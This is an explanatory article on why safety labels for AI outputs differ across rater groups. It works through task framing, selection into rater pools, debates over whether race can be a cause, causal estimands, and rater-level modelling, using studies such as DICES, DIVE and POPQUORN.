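# Why safety labels differ between raters: separating rater identity, task framing and selection into platforms

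## How safety labels are made and why groups of raters differ

AI developers rely heavily on people to judge whether their systems' output is safe. A rater reads or views an item (a text, an image or a conversation) and gives it a safety label, which is a judgement of whether it is safe, toxic, hateful or harmful, given as a category or on a scale. Raters often disagree, and some of the disagreement is between groups. The label gap is the difference between two groups' average labels on the same items. It may come from what the raters value, how the requester set up the task, or which people did the work.

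Different groups of raters can judge the same chatbot reply differently. In one conversation, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot answered, "Great! I will be here when you return!" *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024) reports that, of 96 US raters, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. The share calling it unsafe was 36% among 25 White raters and 70% among 23 Black raters. The study's preprint, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), gives the full count as 104 raters, eight of them unsure. It also reports smaller differences by age (55% of Gen Z against 67% of Gen X and older) and by gender (61% of women against 55% of men).

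The gap between Black and White raters is 34 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance from sample to sample, is the square root of (0.36 × 0.64 / 25) + (0.70 × 0.30 / 23), or about 13.5 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a rough 95% interval of 7 to 61 points. The gap on this item is probably not due to chance alone, but it could be modest or very large.

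Even that reading overstates the evidence, because Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration from 350 that the same raters judged. If the two groups did not differ on any of the 350, about 17 would still produce an interval that excludes zero. The calculation also treats the 48 people as a random sample from some larger population, which they were not. The conversation does show how much a label can depend on the rater pool, meaning the people who actually label after recruitment, acceptance, screening and dropout. In a pool made up only of Black and White raters who answered at these rates, a majority would choose "unsafe" once Black raters made up more than about 41% of the total.

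### From a conversation to a label

The conversation comes from DICES, a public dataset of rated chatbot exchanges. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe in *DICES Dataset* how they built it. Nearly every step involved a choice that could widen or narrow a gap between groups of raters.

The researchers drew 350 conversations, half of them already labelled unsafe, from about 8,000 in which earlier workers had been told to provoke a chatbot into bad answers. A gap between groups of raters on these conversations may be weak evidence of a gap in ordinary chat, where most replies give nobody a reason to object.

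The plan was for 120 US raters, split evenly among twelve groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. In practice, 123 were recruited, and each labelled all 350 conversations.

The requester also sets the task framing, meaning the definitions, instructions, screen layout, question order and pay. DICES raters saw the conversation on the left of the screen and answered questions about the chatbot's last reply on the right. Sixteen safety questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations, and raters could answer yes, no or unsure. The raters were contractors paid a standard wage, but Homan and colleagues do not disclose the amount. Raters reported their demographics only after finishing, so questions about race could not influence the labels.

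The researchers then dropped 19 raters for low-quality work, such as suspiciously fast answers or the same label on every conversation. The preprint also lists unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as a warning sign. The number of Black raters fell from 29 to 23 and the number of White raters from 30 to 25, while all 22 Latine raters stayed.

Last, they combined the answers, counting a whole conversation as unsafe for a rater who answered "yes" to any of the sixteen questions. This rule can magnify small differences between groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters in one group have a 1% chance of answering "yes" to each question and raters in another have a 3% chance, with each answer independent of the others. The first group would call about 15% of conversations unsafe and the second about 39%, so a gap of two percentage points per question becomes a gap of 24 points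 per conversation.

Averaging over raters is another choice in making a label. Aroyo and colleagues found that the crowd's majority label differed from an in-house safety expert's label on 34% of conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe.

### What developers do with the labels

Automated systems now make many safety judgements, and human labels help to build and check them. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard 4, which classifies prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, was trained partly on human preference data and on prompts and replies labelled safe or unsafe. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, used human labels to check its automated judge, GPT-4o. Eighteen bilingual raters labelled a 5% sample of the judged outputs, 3,000 in all, under guidelines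 that mirrored GPT-4o's prompt. GPT-4o's agreement with the raters was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The score might have been different with stricter raters.

Companies may then report only the automated result. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* notes that its listed safety scores come from automated evaluations, not human ones. If a developer trained or tuned such an evaluator on human labels, its scores can reflect the rater pool's leanings without showing that they do. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* points out that benchmark builders often reduce a split between "toxic" and "not toxic" to the most popular answer, which also hides those leanings. The lynching conversation would then be labelled "unsafe", with no record of who disagreed.

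### Three explanations, three remedies

Most people attribute differences between groups of raters to values. In the preprint, Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racial violence have made Black raters more sensitive to a mention of lynching. If so, the difference between groups' labels is informative. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes disagreement that stems from personal beliefs and experience as signal, which researchers should capture and analyse. The remedy is to represent more views by recruiting enough raters from each group, keeping their labels distinguishable, and deciding openly how to combine them. Standard methods for combining labels can exclude views instead. *NUTMEG* (2025) warns that models which treat consensus as correct and disagreement as error risk discarding valid labels from minority groups.

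Task framing could produce the same figures. All the DICES raters had the same instructions, so the wording can create a gap only if it affects groups differently, which is quite possible. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, fitted a simple model to each DICES rater's labels and found that some had judged the whole exchange, including the user's part, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. In a hypothetical case, 36% of both groups object to the reply itself, and about half of the remaining Black raters, but none of the remaining White raters, think the question also covers the user's line. The figures would then be 36% for White raters and 70% for Black raters, with no difference of opinion about the reply. Nobody has shown that this happened, but if it did, the remedy would be to rewrite the task. Context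 also affects labels. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) observes that raters rarely get any, and cites work in which information about an author's probable race or language variety changed judgements of hate speech.

Selection is any process that determines which people, or which members of a group, end up in the pool. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, take the idea from survey research. Their example is a keen cyclist, annoyed by cars in bike lanes, who is more likely than others both to accept a job labelling bike-lane violations and to see violations. For the lynching item, suppose that 70% of Black Americans and 70% of White Americans would call the reply unsafe, but that White people who would object are only a quarter as likely to take such work as White people who would not. Then about 37% of the White raters in the pool will call it unsafe. These numbers are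 again invented, but they are close to the real ones.

A developer can try to correct for selection by recruiting differently or by giving more weight to labels from people who are underrepresented in the pool. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested weighting in a simulation where half the population was quicker to find tweets offensive. When that half was underrepresented in the pool, the trained model's predicted probabilities drifted from the population's views. Its accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Copying the underrepresented raters' labels until the shares matched the population largely fixed the probabilities for offensive language, but not for hate speech, a much rarer label. Copying also cannot supply the views of group members who never joined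 the pool.

A developer who misreads why raters disagree can make things worse. If the raters hold different values, tightening the instructions until their labels agree only hides the difference. Hiring more raters through a channel that deters objectors costs more and repeats the same distortion.

The causes also overlap. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts disagreement into data, task and rater factors, but notes that an ambiguous text can lead different groups to systematically different readings. Oesterling and colleagues add that clarifying a vague policy often means choosing whose view prevails. For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design.

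### A diagram of the causes

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter draw a diagram in which a rater's characteristics affect both how likely they are to take labelling work and how likely they are to give a certain label. A fuller version has six parts, because it divides those characteristics into background and values and adds task framing and attention. An arrow from one part to another means that changing the first would change the second for at least some people. "Joining" covers signing up to a platform, accepting the task and staying in the pool.

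| Arrow | How it could work |
|---|---|
| Background → values | Upbringing and experience shape what a person finds harmful |
| Background → label | A rater who does not know what a lynching tree is may see a harmless errand |
| Background → joining | Income, free time and location affect who looks for this work |
| Background → attention | A rater reading in a second language may tire sooner |
| Values → joining | People who hate reading abuse turn the job down |
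| Values → label | Two raters understand the reply alike and judge it differently |
| Task framing → joining | Pay and content warnings attract some people and deter others |
| Task framing → attention | Long instructions or low pay invite skimming |
| Task framing → label | A definition tells raters whether the user's words count |
| Attention → label | A hurried rater misses the word "lynching" |
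| Attention → joining | Quality filters remove hasty raters |

No arrow runs from joining to the label. Joining decides only whether anyone gets to see the label a person would give.

A potential outcome is the label a given rater would give a given item under a given task framing, whether or not anyone observed it. For a given rater and item, Y(A) is the label under version A of the instructions and Y(B) is the label under version B, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for anything else. The effect of changing the wording from A to B on that rater's label is Y(B) − Y(A). Nobody can observe both labels from a rater who is new to the item, because the first reading would influence the second.

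Potential outcomes help define the estimand, the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate. The 34-point gap is the average of Y among the Black raters who stayed in the DICES pool minus the average among the White raters who stayed, under DICES's own instructions. If task framing explains the gap, it should shrink under better instructions. If selection explains it, the gap should change when the averages include everyone in the two populations, whether or not they joined. A gap that remains after both changes could reflect values, but the table shows that background can also affect ratings through knowledge.

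Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average effect of the wording despite the missing label. If a coin toss decides whether each rater sees version A or version B, the two groups are alike on average in background, values and everything else, so the difference between their average labels estimates that effect. In the diagram, random assignment removes any arrow that might point into task framing. Researchers cannot randomly assign a rater's background, which is one reason people dispute whether identity can be a cause in the same sense.

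Without random assignment, confounders can bias a study's results. A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them move together even if neither causes the other. Suppose a researcher finds that raters with certain values label more items unsafe. The raters' background may have shaped those values and, separately, taught them to recognise coded insults. Comparing raters of similar background would help separate the effect of values from that of background.

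A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts. If the question is how raters' background affects their labels, values are a mediator, and comparing only raters who hold the same values would remove part of the effect under study. Whether to adjust for a variable therefore depends on the question.

A collider is a common effect of two variables, and restricting the data by it can create a false association between them. The collider that matters most for rater pools is joining the platform. In an invented example, 200 of 400 people need the money. In each half, 100 people are at ease with abusive text and 100 are not, so need and ease are unrelated. Everyone joins except the 100 who neither need the money nor feel at ease. Half of the raters who need the money are therefore uneasy, but none of the other raters are. If uneasy raters label a harsh joke unsafe and the others label it safe,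 the pool will show a 50-percentage-point gap between poorer and richer raters, even though money does not affect anyone's judgement. Randomly assigning instructions to raters would not remove this gap, because it happens after people have joined.

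## What it means to say that identity caused a label

Suppose a researcher showed the lynching conversation to random samples of Black and White Americans, with instructions that everyone understood the same way, and still found a gap of 34 points. Selection and task framing could not explain the gap, and many people would say that race caused it. Statisticians, philosophers and legal scholars disagree about what that would mean. For any study that reports an "effect" of raters' race, gender or nationality, the answer affects which raters to compare, which variables to adjust for and what to call the result.

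### Holland's rule

One answer is that there is "no causation without manipulation". *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) defines an effect as the difference between two potential outcomes of the same person, so both outcomes must be possible for that person. Schooling can cause a test score because the pupil could have had different schooling. In Holland's view, race and gender cannot be causes, because someone of a different race or gender would no longer be the same person.

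Holland compared three explanations of a woman's good exam result. "Her teacher coached her" is a causal claim, since the teacher could have withheld the coaching. "She is a woman" means only that women did better than men on average. "She studied" is hard to classify, because an experimenter who prevented her from studying would no longer be testing a voluntary choice. The rule allows unethical or impractical experiments, as long as someone can describe them.

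By this rule, instructions and pay can cause a label but a rater's race cannot, and the 34-point gap is an association. It is also doubtful that a rater's values can be a cause. Holland objected to the claim that pupils' achievement affects their choice of secondary school because it is hard to conceive of achievement as a treatment, and the same is true of a rater's moral convictions. Nationality is a mixed case, because a visa lottery can decide where an adult lives but not where they grew up.

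The conclusion changes if the unit is the item rather than the rater. A requester can randomly assign a conversation to one of two rater pools. The choice of pool is then a treatment, and its effect on the item's label is causal even under Holland's rule. A developer choosing between two suppliers of labels needs to know this effect, but it does not show which feature of the raters produced the difference.

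Other writers reject the rule. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) contrasts it with the approach of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose mathematics of interventions does not require that humans be able to carry them out. According to *Gender disparities in rehospitalisations after coronary artery bypass grafting* (2024), Glymour and Glymour go further and hold that race and sex can be causes because systematic dependence is enough. On these views, the arrows from "background" in the earlier diagram can stay, whereas under Holland's rule they should start from something narrower, such as income or reading in a second language. The effect is no easier to measure without the rule, because a researcher who calls race a cause still has to state what else about a person would change along with it.

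### Identity as a bundle of elements

In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) argued that race is a bundle of elements, such as skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and social status, rather than one fixed attribute. Some of these elements can change, and researchers can study their effects without imagining the same person with a different race.

In their lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) name two obstacles besides manipulation. First, nearly everything in a person's life comes after race, so education and income may be mediators. Second, racial categories are unstable. In Haiti, where most people identify as Black, skin tone explains more economic variation than racial category does, while in Guatemala the categories matter more. A gap between "Black" and "White" raters in an international pool may therefore reflect different things in different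 countries.

In one of the two kinds of study Sen and Wasow recommend, the researcher shows people a cue to somebody's race. The slides give surnames as an example, since about 90% of people called Washington are Black and 98% of people called Yoder are White. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), Greiner and Rubin had already proposed studying perceptions of race instead of race itself. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) gives the well-known example of Bertrand and Mullainathan, who varied names to change how people perceived an individual's race.

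A labelling study could use the same design by showing raters the same post under one surname or the other. This would estimate how the apparent race of the post's author affects the raters' labels. Much causal research about race relies on this design, but it cannot estimate the effect of the raters' own race, because the experimenter cannot change that as they can change a surname.

The other kind of study compares members of one group who differ in a single element, preferably one that policy or chance decided. Suppose some US states began teaching the history of lynching in a certain year. A researcher could compare Black raters who left school just before the change with those who left just after, and estimate how that knowledge affects their labels. The result would apply only to that element in that group. Adding up such results would not give "the effect of race", because the elements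 may work differently in combination and nobody has an agreed list of them. A rater study should therefore start by naming the element it tests, and should not claim to measure the effect of race as a whole.

### The objection to holding all else equal

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argued that the difficulty is conceptual and that better experiments cannot solve it. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. Researchers follow the same logic when they send employers applications that differ only in a sign of race.

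Kohler-Hausmann starts from the premises that history and institutions, such as slavery, immigration law and segregated housing, created racial categories, and that the signs of race change what a person's other traits mean. If both premises are right, two people cannot be identical in everything except race, and a study presented as comparing such people reduces race to skin colour or a name.

None of the 95 defendants from 18 undercover operations in New York was white, but the judge refused them access to the prosecution's records, partly because they could not point to comparable white people whom agents had chosen not to target. Kohler-Hausmann objects that nothing in this method limits what "comparable" may include. Rater studies can have the same problem. A researcher may adjust for education, then neighbourhood, then experience of racism, see the gap shrink each time, and report what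 remains as the effect of race, although those variables are much of what race consists of in the United States.

Kohler-Hausmann's objection to treating the remainder as race itself also applies to studies of raters. On this view, a researcher should report the gap as a difference between socially formed groups and explain how the groups came to differ. Part of the argument does not apply, because Kohler-Hausmann was writing about discrimination, a concept that both describes an act and condemns it, and a rater who calls a chatbot's reply unsafe is not discriminating against anyone.

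In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) challenges the assumption, which Sen and Wasow share with Kohler-Hausmann, that a causal effect of race must hold all else equal. In Leavitt's main example, a prosecutor reads an arrest file. The effect of race could be the difference between the prosecutor's responses to a Black person and a White person who were both in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. It could also be the difference between the responses to a Black person in Brownsville and a White person on the wealthy Upper East Side. Both effects are causal because each compares responses to two files that the same prosecutor might read.

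Whether other traits are held equal can change a finding. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on political candidates who campaigned in Spanish. Hispanic voters showed no detectable preference for a Hispanic candidate when all other traits were held equal, but they did show one when those traits varied as they do between the groups.

Leavitt's effects are effects on a decision-maker of meeting different people. In labelling, the rater is the decision-maker, so the framework does not make the rater's own race a treatment. It does fit if the unit is the item, because an item can be assigned to a Black or a White rater. A requester can then compare raters with the same education, or raters whose education is typical of their group. Neither comparison is right for every purpose. A developer who wants to know how recruiting more Black raters would change its labels needs to compare raters without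 matching them.

### The gap that would remain

Many rater studies fit a regression, a formula that predicts the label from the rater's race and other variables, and report the coefficient on race. In 2014, the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed a way to interpret such coefficients that does not require imagining a change in anyone's race. Suppose the coefficient is 20 points, and falls to 12 when the regression includes education. In their reading, the gap between the two racial groups would shrink from 20 points to 12 if both had the same distribution of education.

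This reading rests on assumptions about education, not race. The study must have measured every important common cause of education and labels, and the formula must allow education to affect labels differently in the two groups. VanderWeele and Robinson warned that a selected population complicates the interpretation, which is a serious problem for rater pools. They also discussed a stronger reading, in which the coefficient is the joint effect of appearance, ancestry and culture, but it requires stronger assumptions. *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH’s selection of proposals* applies their method to reviewers' choice of which grant proposals a panel will discuss, and considers hypothetical changes to the variables that link an applicant's race to that choice.

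*The Gap-Closing Estimand* (Lundberg, 2024) generalised the idea. The researcher chooses something that an intervention could change and asks how large a gap would persist if it were equalised. *The Causal Impact of Segregation on a Disparity* (Lundberg, 2025) illustrates this with eight imaginary people in two categories, "circles" and "diamonds". A quarter of the circles and three quarters of the diamonds will develop a disability, partly because the diamonds more often hold a dangerous job. If everyone had an equal chance of each job, the rates would be a quarter and a half. The gap would fall from a half to a quarter without anyone changing category.

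The answer depends on what "equalise" means. In the analysis of real data, Lundberg equalised occupations only among people with the same level of education, because someone who left school early cannot simply become a teacher. This leaves some segregation in place. A rater study would similarly have to choose whether to equalise an element across whole groups or only among raters of the same age or first language.

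### Four estimands

These positions are easier to apply once the competing quantities have names. Let P and Q be two rater pools, which might be two demographic groups or two suppliers' workforces, and let 1 and 2 be two versions of the task framing. M(P, 1) is the average label that pool P would give to a fixed set of items under version 1. Here are invented figures for the share of items each pool calls unsafe:

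| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool P | 40% | 52% | +12 |
| Pool Q | 44% | 55% | +11 |
| Gap, Q minus P | 4 points | 3 points | −1 |

Four different estimands could all pass for "the effect of identity" or "the effect of the task" in a loosely worded paper:

| Estimand | Notation | What a researcher can randomise |
|---|---|---|
| Label gap under one framing | G(1) = M(Q, 1) − M(P, 1) | Which pool gets each item, but not a rater's identity |
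| Effect of the framing on one pool | E(P) = M(P, 2) − M(P, 1) | Which version each rater sees |
| Change in the gap across framings | G(2) − G(1) = E(Q) − E(P) | Which version each rater sees, within each pool |
| Gap left after equalising an element | R(1) = M\*(Q, 1) − M\*(P, 1) | The element, if anyone can assign it |

The star marks the average label a pool would give if the element, such as values or knowledge, had the same distribution in both pools.

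The change in the gap is the interaction between pool and framing. Here it is −1 point, whether one subtracts the gaps (3 − 4) or the effects (11 − 12). *Measuring Changes in Disparity Gaps* (2022) uses this equality in a study of health insurance to conclude that the change in a gap is a difference between two causal effects. Under Holland's rule, neither gap is a causal effect on a person, but the effect of a treatment on each group is causal. An experimenter can therefore estimate the change in the gap without settling whether identity is a cause. Randomly assigning versions does not explain why pool Q responded less to the new one.

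*Beyond Consensus* reports that the influence of raters' identity depends on the task, which is a reason to expect such interactions. The survey also warns against inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. Even with a four-point gap between P and Q, most raters in Q may label the same way as most raters in P.

The gap-closing estimand needs more information. Suppose that 30% of pool P and 40% of pool Q hold strict views about offensive speech. Under version 1, strict raters in P call 61% of items unsafe and the others 31%, which averages to 40%. In Q the figures are 62% and 32%, which average to 44%. If 35% of each pool held strict views, P would call 41.5% unsafe and Q 42.5%, so the gap would shrink from four percentage points to one. The calculation assumes that raters who became strict would label like the strict raters already in their pool. Later studies of values have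 to defend that assumption, because experimenters cannot assign values to raters.

Knowledge is easier to equalise. A researcher could show every rater a note explaining what a lynching tree is. If they all read and understood it, the label gap left after equalising that knowledge would be the gap under a new task framing. Raters might also take the note as a sign that the researcher expects people to find the reply offensive, and then it would change more than their knowledge.

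### Splitting a difference of 15 points

Now suppose a developer used pool P with version 1 last year and pool Q with version 2 this year, and the share of items labelled unsafe rose from 40% to 55%. How much of the 15-point rise came from changing the task, and how much from changing the pool?

The four figures in the example allow the change from the old arrangement to the new one to be split in two ways. Changing the task first takes pool P from 40% to 52%, and replacing P with Q then takes the figure to 55%, so the task accounts for 12 points and the pool for 3. Changing the pool first takes the figure from 40% to 44%, and changing the task then takes it to 55%, so the pool accounts for 4 points and the task for 11. The splits differ by one point, the size of the interaction. They would agree if changing the task had moved both pools' figures equally.

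Averaging the two orders gives 11.5 points for the task and 3.5 for the pool. This split of the interaction is a convention, and more data would not show whether it is right. A developer with a decision to make can often use the order that fits the decision instead. The new instructions would have had a 12-point effect with last year's raters. If the developer has already moved to pool Q and is considering restoring the old instructions, the relevant effect is 11 points.

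In reality the developer has only two of the four figures, 40% and 55%, and they are compatible with very different splits:

| P under version 2 | Q under version 1 | Points due to the task | Points due to the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 44% | 12 or 11 | 3 or 4 |
| 55% | 40% | 15 | 0 |
| 40% | 55% | 0 | 15 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 or 15 | 15 or 0 |

In the last row, the new pool and the new version have no effect alone, but together they produce the whole rise. This could happen if version 2 contained a phrase that only raters in Q took to cover the user's side of the conversation. More labels under the same two arrangements would make the estimate of the 15-point rise more precise but leave the split as uncertain as before.

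If some raters from pool P labelled the same items under version 2, the developer could calculate the split in which the task changes first. The split in which the pool changes first requires labels from pool Q under version 1, unless the developer assumes that both pools respond equally to the wording. Randomly assigning the two versions within each pool supplies all four figures, one for each pool under each version.

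## The gaps that studies of rater groups have found

Most studies of rater groups give everyone the same task, so they estimate only G(1), the label gap under one framing. They can show how large that gap is and whether it is larger than the gap expected between any two sets of people. However, several well-known studies have overstated the certainty of their findings.

### Separate pools, the same comments

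In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) had three pools of US raters label the same 25,500 comments from news sites. Raters in one pool identified as African American, those in another as LGBTQ, and those in a control pool as neither. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither. Five raters from each pool judged every comment under the same instructions.

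On average the pools hardly differed. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, with a 95% interval of 0.939 to 0.976. If LGBTQ raters called 20% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 19.3% toxic. Compared with the African American pool, the control pool's odds ratio was 0.986, and the interval included 1, the value for no difference. The widest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.714 times those of the African American pool. The control pool was slightly stricter than the African American pool on insults, so the African American pool was not stricter in every category.

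Two groups of raters can differ little on average and still disagree about single comments. The average toxicity scores of the African American and control pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12.4% of comments, and each pool gave the higher score about equally often. But each average came from five raters. If individual labels had a standard deviation of one point (an assumed figure), the averages of two sets of five raters drawn from the same pool would differ by a point or more on over a tenth of comments by chance.

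Goyal and colleagues also found that 71% of the comments with a large difference mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those with no difference. The full set of comments was designed so that about two thirds mentioned an identity group, so 71% is only slightly above the overall share. Comments about identity may simply be harder for anyone to judge.

The comparison held the comments, instructions, country and age range (18 to 35) constant, but it did not control for education, income or politics. The recruiting company also screened applicants with 50 test questions, required 75% accuracy and chose the top scorers. The test avoided ambiguous cases about the two identity groups, but in every pool it may still have removed people who saw toxicity differently from the researchers, which would narrow the gaps.

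### Conversations and images

For chatbot conversations, the clearest differences are between narrow groups. Homan and colleagues combined three rounds of DICES labelling, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations in all. In each of the first two rounds, 96 raters from the United States and India labelled a shared set of 990 conversations. The third round used the set of 350 that includes the lynching conversation.

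With the other characteristics held constant, neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but their combination did. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to do so. Age had a strong effect, but the preprint is inconsistent about its direction. The results section links older generations to fewer "safe" labels, whereas the discussion section describes younger raters as more likely to choose "unsafe".

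The largest differences were between rounds. South Asian raters' estimated chance of calling a conversation safe fell from 63% in the first round to 11% in the third, but the third round had different conversations, more of them unsafe by design, and only US raters. The model adjusted for the round but not for country, so its estimates for South Asian raters may partly reflect the effect of living in India.

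A second model used experts' ratings of how harmful each conversation was. Indigenous raters' chance of choosing "unsafe" rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while White raters' chance rose by only 11 percentage points. But only ten raters were Indigenous, and the estimates for them are imprecise. Indigenous raters with no education beyond high school had an estimated 3.12 times the odds of White raters of choosing "unsafe", with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.79 to 15.71.

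*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) measured agreement instead of averages. Its group association index divides the agreement among a group's members by the agreement between members and outsiders, so a value of 1 means that members agree with each other as much as they agree with outsiders. The index can detect disagreement that the label gap misses. If one group calls the first 50 of 100 conversations unsafe and another group calls the last 50 unsafe, both averages are 50%, although the groups disagree about every conversation.

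In the 350 DICES conversations, neither age nor gender alone was detectably associated with agreement. White men had the highest index, 1.26, and chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women had the lowest, 0.54, so they agreed with raters outside their group more than with one another. Only the White men's result, which came from nine people, remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

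Age and region mattered more in D3, a dataset in which 4,309 raters from eight world regions judged how offensive social media comments were. Raters over 50 from the Chinese cultural sphere had an index of 2.2, the ratio of 0.137 to 0.061. Both figures are on scales where 1 is perfect agreement, so these raters agreed little with anyone.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVE, the dataset with the best-balanced design for images. The team recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of gender, age band and ethnicity through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. The 637 raters who remained after attention checks each judged about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, shown with their prompts, on a five-point scale of harm. All raters used the same form and received the same pay. Because the 30 groups were nearly equal in size, differences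 in age or gender makeup could not explain a difference between ethnic groups.

The raters judged how harmful they found each image themselves (harm to self) and how harmful others would find it (harm to others). For harm to self, a random woman's label was higher than a random man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black against White raters and 0.503 for Gen Z against Gen X. For harm to others, the gender figure fell to 0.52 and the Black–White figure to 0.53. The same people judged the same images, so the size of a gap can depend on the question. However, everyone answered both questions, and one answer may have influenced the other.

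The gaps also depended on content. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and looked for images that panels from one group would usually flag and panels of all other raters would usually pass. Among 450 images about bias, they found 24 to 28 such images (5% to 6%) for each of three groups: South Asian, Latinx and Black raters. The share may be lower in ordinary use, because they had favored images that divided earlier raters.

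Those earlier raters had training in safety policy, and they missed many cases of bias that the DIVE raters reported. The two pools differed in training, and the demographics of the trained raters are unknown, so the difference in reports cannot be confidently attributed to the diversity of the new pool. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of policy knowledge and cultural experience.

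### Fifty labels from one rater

All these studies collect many labels from each person, and some count them as if each came from a different person. The offensiveness ratings in the POPQUORN dataset show how this can go wrong. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited 262 people on Prolific from a sample that matched the US population in sex, age and race. Each rated 50 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive), producing 13,036 labels on 1,500 comments. Everyone answered the same question for the same pay and reported their demographics only after labelling.

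Pei and Jurgens found differences by race but no significant difference between men and women. With gender, age and education held constant, Black raters scored comments 0.18 points higher than Asian raters did, and Hispanic raters scored them 0.41 points lower. Both differences looked far too large to be due to chance. However, the regression gave a separate baseline to each comment but not to each rater.

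Suppose one Hispanic rater is lenient about everything and gives 50 low scores. A model without rater baselines treats those scores as 50 separate pieces of evidence about Hispanic raters, although they are closer to one piece of evidence about one person.

The remedy is a cross-classified model, in which every label belongs to both a rater and an item:

y(i, j) = a + b·x(i) + u(i) + v(j) + e(i, j)

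The label that rater i gives item j is y(i, j), and the overall average is a. Because x(i) is 1 if the rater belongs to the group in question and 0 otherwise, b is the label gap. The term u(i) is a random intercept for the rater, a baseline that raises or lowers all of that rater's labels. The term v(j) is the same kind of baseline for the item, and e(i, j) is the remaining variation. For categories such as safe and unsafe, the formula describes an underlying score that determines the probability of each category. The formula does not show whether a high rater baseline reflects stricter judgement or a different use of the scale.

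Two labels from the same rater are correlated because they share u(i). After allowing for the items, the correlation is ρ = var(u) / (var(u) + var(e)). If each rater gives m labels, the variance of an estimated group gap is larger than it would be with independent labels by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In POPQUORN, each rater gave about 50 labels (m ≈ 50). If the correlation between labels from the same rater is assumed to be 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 13,036 labels then carry about as much information about a group gap as 1,200 labels from 1,200 different people. A standard error calculated as if the labels were independent would be too small by a factor of √10.8, or about 3.3. Doubling the number of raters would double the effective sample size, while doubling the number of labels per rater would raise it by only about 4%.

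Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, checked this by refitting Pei and Jurgens's model with and without rater intercepts. The table gives some of the estimated differences in points, with standard errors in brackets:

| Comparison | Item intercepts only | Item and rater intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| Black against Asian raters | +0.183 (0.045) | +0.187 (0.160) |
| Hispanic against Asian raters | −0.406 (0.078) | −0.397 (0.279) |
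| White against Asian raters | −0.105 (0.038) | −0.099 (0.135) |
| Non-binary raters against men | −0.235 (0.060) | −0.229 (0.215) |

The differences barely changed, but the standard errors grew by a factor of about 3.6, which implies a within-rater correlation of about 0.24. None of the demographic differences remained statistically significant, but the study had too few raters to rule them out. The 95% interval for the gap between Black and Asian raters now runs from −0.13 to 0.50 points, which is compatible with no gap and with a gap of half a point.

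Maurer and colleagues then fitted a larger Bayesian model to POPQUORN and to Measuring Hate Speech, a dataset of social media comments from which they used 17,693 labels by 1,385 raters. The model included hundreds of possible effects of rater characteristics, text features and combinations of the two, and it pulled small or uncertain effects towards zero. In both datasets, the 90% credible interval for the effect of each rater characteristic on its own included zero.

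In some datasets, the effect of age depended on other factors. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'. In Measuring Hate Speech, older raters gave lower scores than younger raters among conservatives, but higher scores among liberals. Opposite effects like these can cancel out in an average, so a dataset can show no overall effect of age even when age affects ratings.

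An interaction between a rater's group and a feature of the text is also easier to detect than a gap between groups, because each rater serves as their own comparison. A lenient rater gives low scores to comments with and without hateful words, so the leniency cancels out when the two sets of scores are compared. But raters may also differ in how strongly they react to such words. The model left out this variation because including it took too much computation, so the evidence for these interactions may be overstated too.

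They also split the raters of D3CODE, a dataset of online comments, into two random halves with similar demographics and fitted the model to each. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves, which suggests treating them with caution.

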